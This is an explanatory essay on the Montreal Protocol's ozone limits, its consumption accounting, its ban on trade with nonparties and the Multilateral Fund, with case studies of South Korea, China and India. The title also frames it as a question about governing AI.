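# The Montreal Protocol's grace periods, adjustments and trade bans on nonparties, and whether they would work for AI

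## The ozone problem and the terms agreed in 1987

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed to it on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Every state has since joined, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) notes is rare for a treaty in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). If current policies hold, the WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else. Weather can hide the recovery in any one year. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) ranked the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and its scientists blamed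 an unusually powerful polar vortex. One of NASA's collaborators estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

The founding members promised to halve their consumption of the most important of these chemicals. Developed countries later agreed to end that consumption by 1996, as the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre recounts in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). The treaty combined strict limits with a membership of every state, which seems unlikely under the usual reasoning about treaties. DeSombre attributes much of this to the treaty's design, but she also thinks the problem was relatively easy because the chemicals were specific and man-made, and their main producers could profit from the replacements.

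### How CFCs and halons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. All the ozone in the atmosphere would make a layer only about three millimetres thick if it were brought down to the ground and compressed, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), from the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel. That small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens immune systems and damages crops and marine life.

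Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap to make, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable, and industry used them widely in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, and to blow foam, clean electronics and degrease metal. Halons, which contain bromine, went mainly into commercial and military fire-protection systems. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists these uses.

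The stability that made CFCs and halons useful also makes them dangerous to the ozone layer. Most gases released at ground level react with something or wash out in the rain. CFCs and halons mostly do neither, so they build up in the lower atmosphere until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle, meaning that they come out of the reaction intact and can react again. A single atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before it returns to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it, as NOAA explains in *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion*. The main ozone-depleting gases last from about one year to a hundred, so some of what factories released in the 1980s is still destroying ozone.

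Most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but the gases that last for decades are about equally abundant in the stratosphere of both hemispheres (*Twenty Questions*, 2018), because winds mix them through the lower atmosphere faster than anything removes them. A tonne of CFC-12 released in Seoul therefore does the same harm as a tonne released in Chicago, and the worst of that harm occurs over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

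### Free riding, depth and participation

The OECD calls the ozone layer "the classic example of a public good". Nobody can exclude others from its protection, and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. If a state that uses 2 per cent of the world's CFCs gave them up while everyone else carried on, it would pay in full for its new chemicals and equipment, but its people would escape only about 2 per cent of the damage. If everyone else gave them up and it carried on, its people would escape about 98 per cent of the damage and it would pay nothing. Unless CFCs are very cheap to replace, the state does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. This is free riding, and if every state reasons the same way, none will cut its use of CFCs.

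Events in the 1970s and 1980s only partly fit this picture. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in March 1978, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records in *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. So some states acted without waiting for the rest, at least where the cut was easy. World CFC production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, but by 1986 it had returned to its mid-1970s level, according to the American chemical company DuPont. Growth in other uses or other countries had offset the cuts.

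A treaty's depth is how much it makes states change their behaviour, and its participation is how many of the relevant states join. The incentive to free ride suggests a trade-off between the two. Deeper cuts make joining more expensive and staying out more attractive, since an outsider enjoys a better-protected ozone layer and can sell the restricted chemicals in markets that the members' producers have left. On this reasoning, negotiators have to choose between small changes by nearly all states and large changes by a few.

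However, this reasoning assumes that a state loses nothing by staying out, and that a member's spending buys only its own small contribution to protecting the ozone layer. Both assumptions are weak. A treaty that penalises outsiders or pays for members' conversion makes joining more attractive. Whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on the state and what it stands to lose.

### From the 1974 hypothesis to the 1987 treaty

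In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise intact to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Governments first responded with research, under a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsored in 1977. Negotiations on limits began in 1981 and went slowly. According to the OECD review, the United States wanted other countries to control particular uses, starting with aerosols, which would have cost it little because it already had such controls at home. The European Community preferred to limit the capacity of CFC factories. The two sides had still not agreed when the talks produced their first treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in March 1985.

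Members of the Vienna Convention agreed to cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate" measures. The convention does not limit any chemical, but it sets out a procedure for adding protocols with real obligations later. Lawyers call this a framework convention. DeSombre argues that it led to a stronger and earlier agreement than governments would have reached if they had waited to negotiate until they were ready to accept serious cuts.

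Two months after the Convention, the British Antarctic Survey reported that a "hole" was appearing in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The discovery stirred public opinion and helped persuade industry that controls were coming. But DeSombre stresses that the negotiators of 1987 still had no clear evidence that human activity was destroying the ozone layer, and that no one had measured any harm to people or crops. They were acting on a theory and on laboratory chemistry. The list of chemicals also stayed open until late. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, two months before the final conference, still had the words "and other ozone-depleting substances" in square brackets, which drafters use to mark wording not yet agreed.

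In 1987 American industry used a third of all the CFCs produced in the world. According to figures the OECD quotes, US companies sold more than $500 million worth of the chemicals a year, while the goods and services that involved them came to $28 billion a year and more than $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them. Finding something else to run the refrigerators and air conditioners therefore mattered more than the lost sales of a few producers.

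DuPont made nearly 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, and until 1986 it argued that further regulation should wait for better science. In September of that year Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, announced that the company supported a protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. DuPont still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it changed its position because consumption was growing again, every model now predicted serious ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. Glas added that substitutes could be on the market in volume in about five years if there were incentives, which neither customers nor regulators had yet provided. One candidate, then called CFC-22 and now HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production.

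DuPont had come to accept a limit on growth, but that was far short of halving production. When the treaty was signed, a company spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that there was no need for treaty-imposed cutbacks, that alternatives were five to seven years away and that they would cost two to five times as much as CFCs (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). It was only in March 1988, after a scientific report had linked CFCs to a 2.3 per cent thinning of the ozone layer between 1969 and 1986, that DuPont's chairman promised to stop making them, but he set no date (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

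DeSombre attributes the shift to competition. American producers expected strict rules at home in any case, did not want foreign rivals to escape them, and stood to sell substitutes abroad if other countries also had to give up CFCs. The company's own statement partly supports this explanation, since it lists "significant trade and economic equity questions" as a reason why only joint action by many countries would work.

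### The original limits

Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol on the day it was adopted, according to the list of signatures in the original text, published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Another 21 states signed within the year the text allowed. China, India and South Korea did not sign.

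The Protocol of 1987 covered eight chemicals, which it calls controlled substances. The limits for developed countries were these:

| Chemicals | Yearly consumption, as a share of the 1986 level | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-11, -12, -113, -114 and -115 | 100 per cent (a freeze) | 1 July 1989 |
| The same five CFCs | 80 per cent | 1 July 1993 |
| The same five CFCs | 50 per cent | 1 July 1998 |
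| Halon-1211, -1301 and -2402 | 100 per cent (a freeze) | 1 January 1992 |

Each country measures its cuts from its 1986 level, called the baseline. Because that year was already over, no founding member could raise its allowance by producing more, apart from a narrow exception for factories already planned or under construction. The last step, to 50 per cent, was less firm than the others because two-thirds of the parties voting could cancel it, if they accounted for two-thirds of the members' consumption.

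The protocol also limited production, on the same dates and at the same percentages. However, a producer could exceed its limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 output, or 15 per cent at the final step, to supply developing countries or to take over production from another member's plant. According to the OECD, the protocol controlled both production and consumption to keep any one region from gaining a commercial advantage.

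Under Article 16, the treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force. If these conditions were not met in time, the treaty would start 90 days after they were. A threshold of this kind reassures states that ratify early that they will not be cutting alone while their competitors carry on. It also gave the largest consumers something close to a veto. The United States used about a third of the world's CFCs, so the treaty could hardly start without it. The United States ratified in April 1988. The European Community and seven of its member states, including Britain, West Germany and Italy, ratified on 16 December, about two weeks before the target date.

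The threshold, though, gave the states that made up the last third of consumption no incentive to join. Article 17 at least kept them from gaining by waiting. A state that joined late immediately took on the obligations that already bound the founders, unless it qualified for the later deadlines open to developing countries.

### How the treaty measures consumption

The Protocol does not measure how much CFC gas escapes into the air, or even how much people use. Consumption, in the treaty's sense, is production plus imports minus exports. Each country works it out for a whole group of chemicals at a time, the five CFCs being one group and the three halons another, and weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone that a given mass of the chemical destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11, as NOAA defines it in *Terminology* (2018). For a group of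 chemicals $i$, the formula is

$$C = \sum_i w_i \,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the ozone-depleting potential and $P_i$, $M_i$ and $X_i$ are the tonnes produced, imported and exported. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a potential of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The halons are much worse, at 3.0, 10.0 and 6.0.

Suppose that a developed country dealt in two of the CFCs in 1986, in these invented quantities:

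| | Produced | Imported | Exported | Net tonnes | Potential | Weighted tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-12 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 1.0 | 8,000 |
| CFC-113 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 4,000 |

The country's baseline is 12,000 weighted tonnes, so from July 1998 it may consume up to 6,000. It can choose how to meet that limit. It can give up CFC-113 entirely and cut CFC-12 by a quarter, to 6,000 tonnes. Or it can give up CFC-12 and let its consumption of CFC-113 grow to 7,500 tonnes, because 7,500 times 0.8 is also 6,000. This choice lowers the cost of complying, since each country can start with whichever chemical is easiest to replace. Countries can make these trade-offs only within a group of chemicals, so they cannot make up for excess CFCs by cutting halons.

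Two details of the definition of consumption affect trade. CFCs inside a finished product do not count, so importing a refrigerator does not add to a country's consumption. And from 1993 a country could no longer subtract its exports to nonparties, the states that had not joined the treaty. If all 3,000 tonnes of CFC-12 exports in the example went to nonparties, and nothing else changed, the country's consumption would rise from 12,000 to 15,000 weighted tonnes. The OECD reads the rule as a way of getting exporters to press their customers to join.

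### Four features beyond the limits

The protocol's grace period and adjustment procedure also bear on how strict limits and wide membership came to coexist. Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person could delay each step by ten years. Through an adjustment, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the decision binds all of them without fresh ratification. An amendment, such as one that adds a new chemical, binds only the states that ratify it.

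The parties agreed on the third, the Multilateral Fund, in London in 1990. Through it, developed countries would pay the extra costs of conversion in developing ones. The 1987 text had committed the parties only to "facilitate" aid and access to technology. It did include the trade ban, in Article 4, which gave each party one year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing controlled substances from any state that had not joined.

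## The ban on trade with nonparties and South Korea's decision to join

The import ban took effect on 1 January 1990 and was the first of six restrictions in Article 4. A state that stayed outside the treaty could expect to lose its foreign supply of CFCs, then its foreign customers for goods that contained them, and perhaps also its customers for goods that a factory had merely used them to make. The OECD names two aims: to encourage every state to join, and to keep production from moving to the states that had not. Each restriction had its own timetable in the 1987 wording, which UNEP's *Article 4* reproduces:

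| What the measure covers | 1987 text | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports of the chemicals from nonparties | Ban within one year of the treaty's entry into force | In force from 1 January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals to nonparties | Ban from 1 January 1993, for developing-country parties only | Ban for all parties from the same date, under the London Amendment |
| Imports of products containing the chemicals | List within three years, ban within a year of the list taking effect | Ban due by 27 May 1993 |
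| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decision on feasibility within five years | No ban, after a study in 1993 |
| Exports of technology for making or using the chemicals | Parties "shall discourage" them | Never became a ban |
| New subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a nonparty make the chemicals | Parties shall refrain from providing them | Still in force |

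### Cutting off the supply

The original export ban applied only to Article 5 parties, the developing countries entitled to later deadlines. This seems odd, because developed countries made most of the world's CFCs and could go on selling them to anyone. The reason is probably that the treaty already discouraged developed countries from exporting to nonparties. From 1993 those exports would count against their own limits, whereas a developing country in its grace period had no scheduled cuts to meet.

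Suppose a party with a consumption limit of 80 units produces 100, imports none and exports 20 to a nonparty. In 1992 it can subtract those exports, so it reports consumption of 80. In 1993 it can't, so the same production and trade count as consumption of 100, which is 20 over the limit. To comply, it can produce 20 fewer units and either stop exporting or supply 20 fewer units to its own refrigerator makers. But if the customer joins the treaty, the party can subtract the exports again and return to 80 without changing anything, which gives it a reason to want the customer to join. A separate limit on production applies in every case.

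Under this rule, a nonparty could still have obtained supplies by outbidding the exporter's customers at home. The London Amendment of 1990 ended this option by requiring every party, developed or developing, to ban exports of the original CFCs and halons to nonparties from 1 January 1993. UNEP's *Article 4* gives this wording, which is now in force. According to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, so the wider ban was law before the narrower one was due to start. However, for a developed country that had ratified the 1987 treaty but not the amendment, the accounting rule remained the only restraint on such exports.

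National law also lagged behind the treaty. The United States did not make its export ban legally binding until January 1994, a year late, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). EPA had already asked American companies to stop exporting to nonparties, and it believed they had done so.

Article 4 was much weaker on technology. Parties had to discourage the export of CFC plants and know-how to nonparties and could not subsidise or insure such exports, but did not have to ban them. (Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing alternatives, was exempt from both restrictions.) A nonparty with money could therefore still hope to buy or build a factory and do without imported CFCs. This mattered for South Korea, which was building up its own production.

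### When the ban on products began

If Article 4 had covered only the chemicals themselves, a nonparty could have put its CFCs into refrigerators and sold those instead. The parties closed this route with a list of products, adopted in Nairobi in June 1991. UNEP's *Annex D* (1991) has six entries:

- vehicle air conditioners
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air-conditioning and heat-pump equipment
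- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which manufacturers use to make polyurethane foam

A family moving house could take its old refrigerator along, since the list leaves out personal and household effects.

Parties had to ban imports of these products by 27 May 1993. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the UN circulated the list of products on 27 November 1991 and it became effective on 27 May 1992. Article 4 gave parties one year from then to ban the imports. Hong Kong's *Ozone Layer Protection (Products Containing Scheduled Substances) (Import Banning) Regulation* is dated 27 May 1993, but the American ban started on 10 January 1994, more than seven months late. A summary box in the OECD's paper gives May 1992 as the start of the ban, though the paper's main text correctly says that the list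 took effect that month and that parties then had a year to act.

Parties could also object to the list, which freed them from having to enforce it, but only Singapore did so. On the day the list took effect, Singapore's government notified the UN that it was still studying whether the controls were feasible. For the time being, it would ban only aerosols and cooling equipment other than domestic refrigerators and freezers.

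By the time the product ban applied, there was little trade left for it to stop. Between March and December 1993 the number of parties rose from 91 to 126, and EPA noted that they now included every known producer of the chemicals. Since parties could no longer export CFCs to nonparties either, a nonparty would have struggled to get CFCs for products such as refrigerators. The agency thought the risk of such imports so small that it dropped the idea of making American importers keep records of them. The parties never drew up lists of products for the chemicals they added in 1990 and 1992, largely because the main producers had joined and the chemicals were due to be phased out before any such ban could start.

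### Goods made with CFCs but not containing them

The fourth measure would have affected far more trade than the other three combined. When the negotiators wrote Article 4, manufacturers used CFCs at some stage in making a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The parties had to decide by the start of 1994 whether they could ban imports of such goods from nonparties. They gave the question to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, their expert advisory body.

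The panel reported in 1993 that a ban was not worth its cost, for reasons the OECD summarises. Laboratory tests could detect traces of the chemical in some goods, but only at great expense. In others, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, tests could detect nothing, so a customs officer could not have told a circuit board washed in CFCs from one washed in water. Each product had also used very little of the chemical, so stopping it at the border would have done almost nothing for the ozone layer. Certificates from manufacturers would have avoided the need for laboratory tests, but somebody would have had to check them in factories in countries outside the treaty.

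The parties accepted the advice at their meeting in Bangkok in November 1993 but kept the power to impose a ban. In UNEP's *Decision V/17* they called a ban "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the question regularly. Four years later, the OECD considered it unlikely that they would ever use the power.

So the widest of the trade restrictions never took effect. But it remained possible for more than six years, from September 1987 to November 1993, and the government of a country that exported electronics had to decide during that time whether to join the treaty. Even if it guessed that inspectors would be unable to detect the solvent, it could not have known that the parties would decline to impose the restriction.

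### The exemption for nonparties that complied

Article 4(8) allows parties to trade with a nonparty if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and with Article 4 itself, and if it has submitted data to show this. Complying with Article 4 means refusing trade with other nonparties, so they cannot trade through the exempt state. In 1987 the exemption covered only imports from the complying state. The amended text also covers exports to it, which became necessary once every party had to ban exports to nonparties.

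Colombia was the first to benefit. It had not joined by the time the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, but it had submitted data that satisfied them. Its exemption under UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* ran from 1 January 1993, when the export ban began, until the Protocol and the London Amendment entered into force for Colombia.

The same meeting offered others a quicker route. Any nonparty that submitted its data by 31 March 1993 would count as complying until the parties could review the figures in November. According to EPA, fourteen nonparties to the Protocol did so, as did eight states that had joined the Protocol but not the London Amendment. For trade purposes, a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a nonparty for that chemical. Taiwan had also submitted data, but EPA did not consider it a "State not party to this Protocol", the term used in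 Article 4. When asked what would happen if Taiwan stopped complying, EPA said it would review its options.

Hong Kong used the exemption during a diplomatic delay. The Protocol already covered the territory, which was then British, but the London Amendment did not. Extending the amendment required consultation with China because the obligations would continue after the 1997 handover. According to a restricted paper by the Hong Kong Government (1993), officials wanted the amendment to apply from 1 January 1993 "in order to avoid trade restrictions" and put the proposal to the Chinese side in October 1992. China had not given a substantive reply by that date. In early March Hong Kong submitted its data, and so avoided the restrictions while it waited for China, which agreed in June.

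A developing country that stayed out of the Protocol and asked for this exemption had to cut faster than one that joined. Article 4(8) requires compliance with the standard limits, and the Hong Kong paper confirms that the data had to match the schedule for developed countries. Only parties get the ten-year delay. A country that stayed out also could not expect money from the Multilateral Fund, so most developing countries would have been better off joining. The exemption was mainly useful to governments that already complied and needed time to finish their paperwork. Later meetings applied it in that way to states from Belgium to Kenya that had not yet ratified an amendment, as UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* shows.

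The exemption also helped to justify Article 4 as a whole. It let the parties argue that they were penalising states for harming the ozone layer rather than for staying out of a treaty, an argument they might have needed in a trade dispute.

### Whether the ban broke trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) has administered since 1995, limits how members may treat each other's goods. Article I requires a member to treat every other member's products at least as well as it treats like products from any other country. Article XI forbids most import and export bans. If a party to the Montreal Protocol buys CFC-12 from another party but refuses the identical chemical from a nonparty that belongs to GATT, the refusal appears to breach both articles.

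The defence would have rested on the general exceptions in Article XX, three of which might apply. Paragraph b covers measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph d covers measures necessary to enforce other laws that are consistent with GATT. Paragraph g covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts production or consumption at home. A measure must also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

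The OECD lists arguments the parties could have made in defense of the trade measures. The ozone layer is an exhaustible resource, and its loss harms people, animals and plants. The protocol's limits rested on international scientific and economic assessments and on a broad consensus of states. The trade measures were one part of a larger package, and Article 4(8) exempted nonparties that complied with the protocol.

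The legal case for the ban is good but has weak points. GATT panels had refused to call a measure "necessary" if the country could reasonably have used another that interfered less with trade. A complainant might have proposed paying states to join instead, which the parties were already doing by 1991. Paragraph (g) avoids this problem because it does not contain the word "necessary". The charge of discrimination looks harder to answer. A developing country inside the treaty could increase its use of CFCs for years and keep trading, while one outside that did the same lost its trade. The parties could have replied that only the first had accepted a date for stopping. It is unclear whether a panel would have accepted that reply, and the OECD declined to predict how a case would end. A ban on goods made with CFCs would have been even harder to defend, because it would have treated physically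 identical circuit boards differently depending on whether they had been cleaned with CFCs.

In 1992, the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade and Environment* reported concern that the trade provisions of widely accepted environmental treaties might fail if a state challenged them under GATT. But by 1997 the OECD had found no formal dispute over the Protocol's trade measures, in the WTO or anywhere else.

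The lack of complaints does not show that the ban was lawful. The OECD attributes it partly to governments' political reluctance to attack a treaty that so many others had signed. There were also fewer possible complainants each year. A nonparty with enough trade at stake to bring a case also had enough at stake to join the Protocol, or at least to comply and ask for an exemption. South Korea belonged to GATT and could have brought a case, but it chose to join the Protocol. It now relies on paragraph (g) for a restriction it applies under the Protocol, according to the WTO's register entry *Corea, República de #9071 (v.1)*.

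### Whether factories moved

The second aim of Article 4 was to keep companies from moving production outside the treaty. Without the import ban, a chemical company could have shut a plant in Ohio, opened one in a nonparty country and shipped the CFCs back. Ohio would have lost jobs with no benefit to the ozone layer. EPA explained in 1993 that the ban would discourage such moves by closing the US market to the relocated plants' products. The company could still have sold them in the host country and to other nonparties, but that market shrank with each country that joined the treaty.

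The OECD found hardly any documented examples of a company moving production to escape the controls, and it counts this as a success for the treaty. It is less clear how much the trade ban contributed. Moving to escape the controls only made sense while there were nonparties worth moving to, so anything that persuaded states to join, including the Multilateral Fund, also discouraged relocation. Companies also had less reason to build new CFC plants because substitutes were arriving faster than they had expected. And a company that wanted to keep making CFCs could do so legally in developing countries that had joined the treaty, where the grace period allowed production to grow.

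### South Korea

According to the OECD, South Korea is perhaps the most important example of a state that joined because of the trade ban. In 1986 it used 11,500 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which was about a quarter of China's consumption and nearly five times India's. Domestic production met 36 per cent of its needs in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. The OECD thought South Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. If the share met by domestic production had kept rising by 16 percentage points a year, it would have reached 100 per cent in 1993, just as the parties' ban on exports to nonparties came into force.

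Joining also looked expensive, because early estimates put the cost of converting South Korean industry far above anything the country could expect to receive from the Multilateral Fund. By the usual free-rider reasoning, a state with a growing CFC industry, high conversion costs and a small share of the world's consumption should have stayed out.

The main argument on the other side concerned electronics. South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of them in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. But a finished television or memory chip does not contain the CFC solvent used to clean its parts. Annex D's list of products does not include electronics, and neither the import ban on chemicals nor the ban on exports to nonparties would have kept South Korean televisions out of the United States. Only the provision on goods made with, but not containing, CFCs could have done so, and the parties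 abandoned that idea in November 1993, 21 months after South Korea joined. UNEP dates South Korea's accession to 27 February 1992 and its ratification of the London Amendment to 10 December 1992.

If the electronics trade moved South Korea to join, then it joined to avoid a penalty that nobody ever imposed and that experts soon judged impractical. But the threat did not have to be very credible to matter. Suppose the government saw a one in ten chance of a ban on electronics made with CFCs, and expected a ban to hit a tenth of its electronics exports. Both numbers are invented, and both are low. The expected loss would still be $135 million in sales a year, at a time when the Multilateral Fund's initial budget for all developing countries was $160 million over three years. Lost sales are not lost profits, though, and the $13.5 billion in electronics exports used for this estimate includes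 goods made without CFCs and goods sold to countries outside the treaty.

The other trade measures added to the pressure. In 1990 South Korea still imported nearly half of its CFCs, and its imports from parties would have stopped in January 1993. Annex D would have kept it from selling parties any air-conditioned cars or refrigerators that contained CFCs. A government could make up for lost imports by building more CFC factories, but this would not make up for lost customers.

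South Korea had other reasons to join as well, and the OECD lists six that applied to it as they did to other countries:

- Its people needed the ozone layer too, and public awareness of the problem had soared.
- It could hope for financial help with the cost of conversion.
- It could get technical cooperation on substitutes.
- As a developing country it could claim the ten-year grace period.
- The accounting rule gave its foreign suppliers a reason to press it to join.
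- The big multinationals had made it clear that they were abandoning CFCs for newer technology.

Money is probably the weakest of these explanations. The expected payments were well below the expected costs, and South Korea eventually agreed not to draw on the Fund. The grace period had been on offer since 1987, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. It also turned out to be insecure, because South Korea lost its status as an Article 5 party when its consumption rose above 0.3 kilograms per person after it joined, and did not regain it until consumption fell below that limit in 1994. The multinationals' decision is harder to dismiss. An electronics exporter that expected its American and Japanese rivals to switch to better cleaning methods would have wanted to switch too, even without the treaty, so joining would have cost it less than the early estimates implied.

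South Korea acceded three months after the UN had circulated the list of banned products and ten months before the export ban, which fits the trade explanation. The timing also fits most of the other explanations, because the Multilateral Fund, the London Amendment and the industry's retreat from CFCs all came in the few years before 1992. The OECD infers the government's motive from what the country stood to lose and quotes no South Korean official on it. It concedes that nobody can tell how much each incentive mattered. Hong Kong offers better evidence of motive, because its officials wrote that they wanted the London Amendment in order to avoid trade restrictions. But Hong Kong had been meeting the amendment's obligations since 1991, so the ban may have changed little there beyond making those obligations formal.

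Joining the protocol did not mean an immediate cut for South Korea either. Its consumption in 1994 was 13,100 weighted tonnes, about 14 per cent more than in 1986, while Japan's had fallen by 85 per cent. South Korea's consumption had been higher in between, as its change of status shows, so some reduction did follow. The trade ban could get South Korea to join, and joining committed it to a schedule that would bind it later. As a member, South Korea also had to apply the ban to others, which it did not always do. UNEP records that in 2008 and 2009 it exported 55 tonnes of HCFCs, the milder substitutes for CFCs, to a state that was a nonparty for those chemicals.

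South Korea's case makes it plausible that the threat of losing export markets can outweigh a large conversion cost, even when the threat is vague and the state could make the restricted chemical itself. But it is only one case, and a favourable one, because South Korea depended on exports to the countries that had joined first. A state that could make its own CFCs and sell the refrigerators to its own people had much less to fear from Article 4. The OECD concludes that the trade ban alone did not give such states enough reason to join. The most important of these states were India and China.

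## India, China and the creation of the Multilateral Fund

Before June 1990, the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that joined a ten-year delay in meeting its controls and restricted trade with those that stayed out. This was enough to persuade many countries that used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. More than twenty developing countries had joined by the time the parties met in London that month, most of them since the middle of 1989, according to the depositary's register, the United Nations' *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*. India and China had not joined, and although they used very little of the chemicals per person, both were industrialising. DeSombre cites an estimate from the time that the two would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

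### Why the trade ban was not enough

Countries without CFC factories had an obvious reason to join, because members could keep importing CFCs for at least another decade. China and India made their own CFCs and had large domestic markets, so the trade ban threatened them much less.

China and India could also have weakened the ban for other nonparties by staying outside the treaty. Article 4 binds only the parties, so one nonparty can sell CFCs to another. If a small country with no CFC factory had decided in 1992 not to join, it would soon have had almost nobody to buy from with China and India in the treaty. If they had stayed out too, it could have bought CFCs from them and perhaps sold them air conditioners in return. DeSombre calls this danger a separate trading bloc and argues that it could have caused the ban to undermine participation. No such bloc formed, so nobody knows how large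 it would have become. But Mexico was the only developing country with CFC production that signed at the start, which suggests that producers did not fear the ban much.

The grace period had a different weakness. It postponed the cost of conversion but provided no money to cover it. The cost was also about to rise, because in London the parties decided to end the use of halons by 2000 and added ten more CFCs to the treaty with the same final date. With the ten-year delay, a developing country would have until 2010 to give up these chemicals and the original five CFCs. The 1987 treaty had required it only to halve its CFC use and freeze its halon use.

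### The London bargain

The developing countries wanted money to cover these costs. They also wanted the replacement technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", as the OECD reports. The United States at first opposed a fund because, according to DeSombre, it feared that if developed countries paid to protect the ozone layer, developing countries would expect them to pay for other environmental problems too. The ozone money was modest compared with what a problem like climate change would require.

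The compromise is in the London Amendment (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990). Its new Article 10 created a financial mechanism, including the Multilateral Fund, to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance. Donors had to provide this money on top of their other aid, so they could not relabel what they already gave.

Developing countries also gained power over decisions. Under the 1987 rules, tightening the limits required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, and those parties had to account for at least half of all parties' consumption, which favoured the big users. The amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. Votes about the Fund follow the same rule.

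They got weaker terms on technology than they had asked for. Article 10A requires each party to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". This wording allows companies to charge for their patents. The OECD found that most of the technology arrived through projects the Fund paid for and through bilateral aid, so this funding largely resolved the question of terms.

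The wording also addresses the American worry about precedent. Under Article 10(10), the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. A new paragraph in the preamble describes the sums needed as predictable and able to make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. The drafters probably meant these as reasons to treat ozone as a special case, since in 1990 it would have been hard to call the cost of dealing with climate change predictable.

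These safeguards did not work. DeSombre, writing in 2000, found that every major global environmental agreement negotiated since had included aid for developing countries' incremental costs. She adds that the newer agreements went further, citing the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which makes developing countries' performance depend on the money and technology they receive. But Article 5(5) of the London Amendment already had nearly the same wording, so this part of the precedent was also set in 1990. It is less clear how much the precedent has cost donors, because a promise to pay "agreed" costs leaves the amount to be negotiated each time.

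### When China, India and Brazil joined

DeSombre writes that China joined the Protocol immediately after the parties had specified the Fund, followed by India and Brazil in 1992. The UN register also lists India's accession in 1992, on 19 June, but it lists China's on 14 June 1991, almost a year after the London meeting, and Brazil's on 19 March 1990, three months before the meeting. The 1992 date for Brazil probably comes from the London Amendment, which Brazil ratified on 1 October 1992, according to *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

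Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand joined before the Fund existed, the latter two in 1989. They are therefore not good examples of states that the money brought in, unless their governments were counting on the outcome of negotiations that were still going on.

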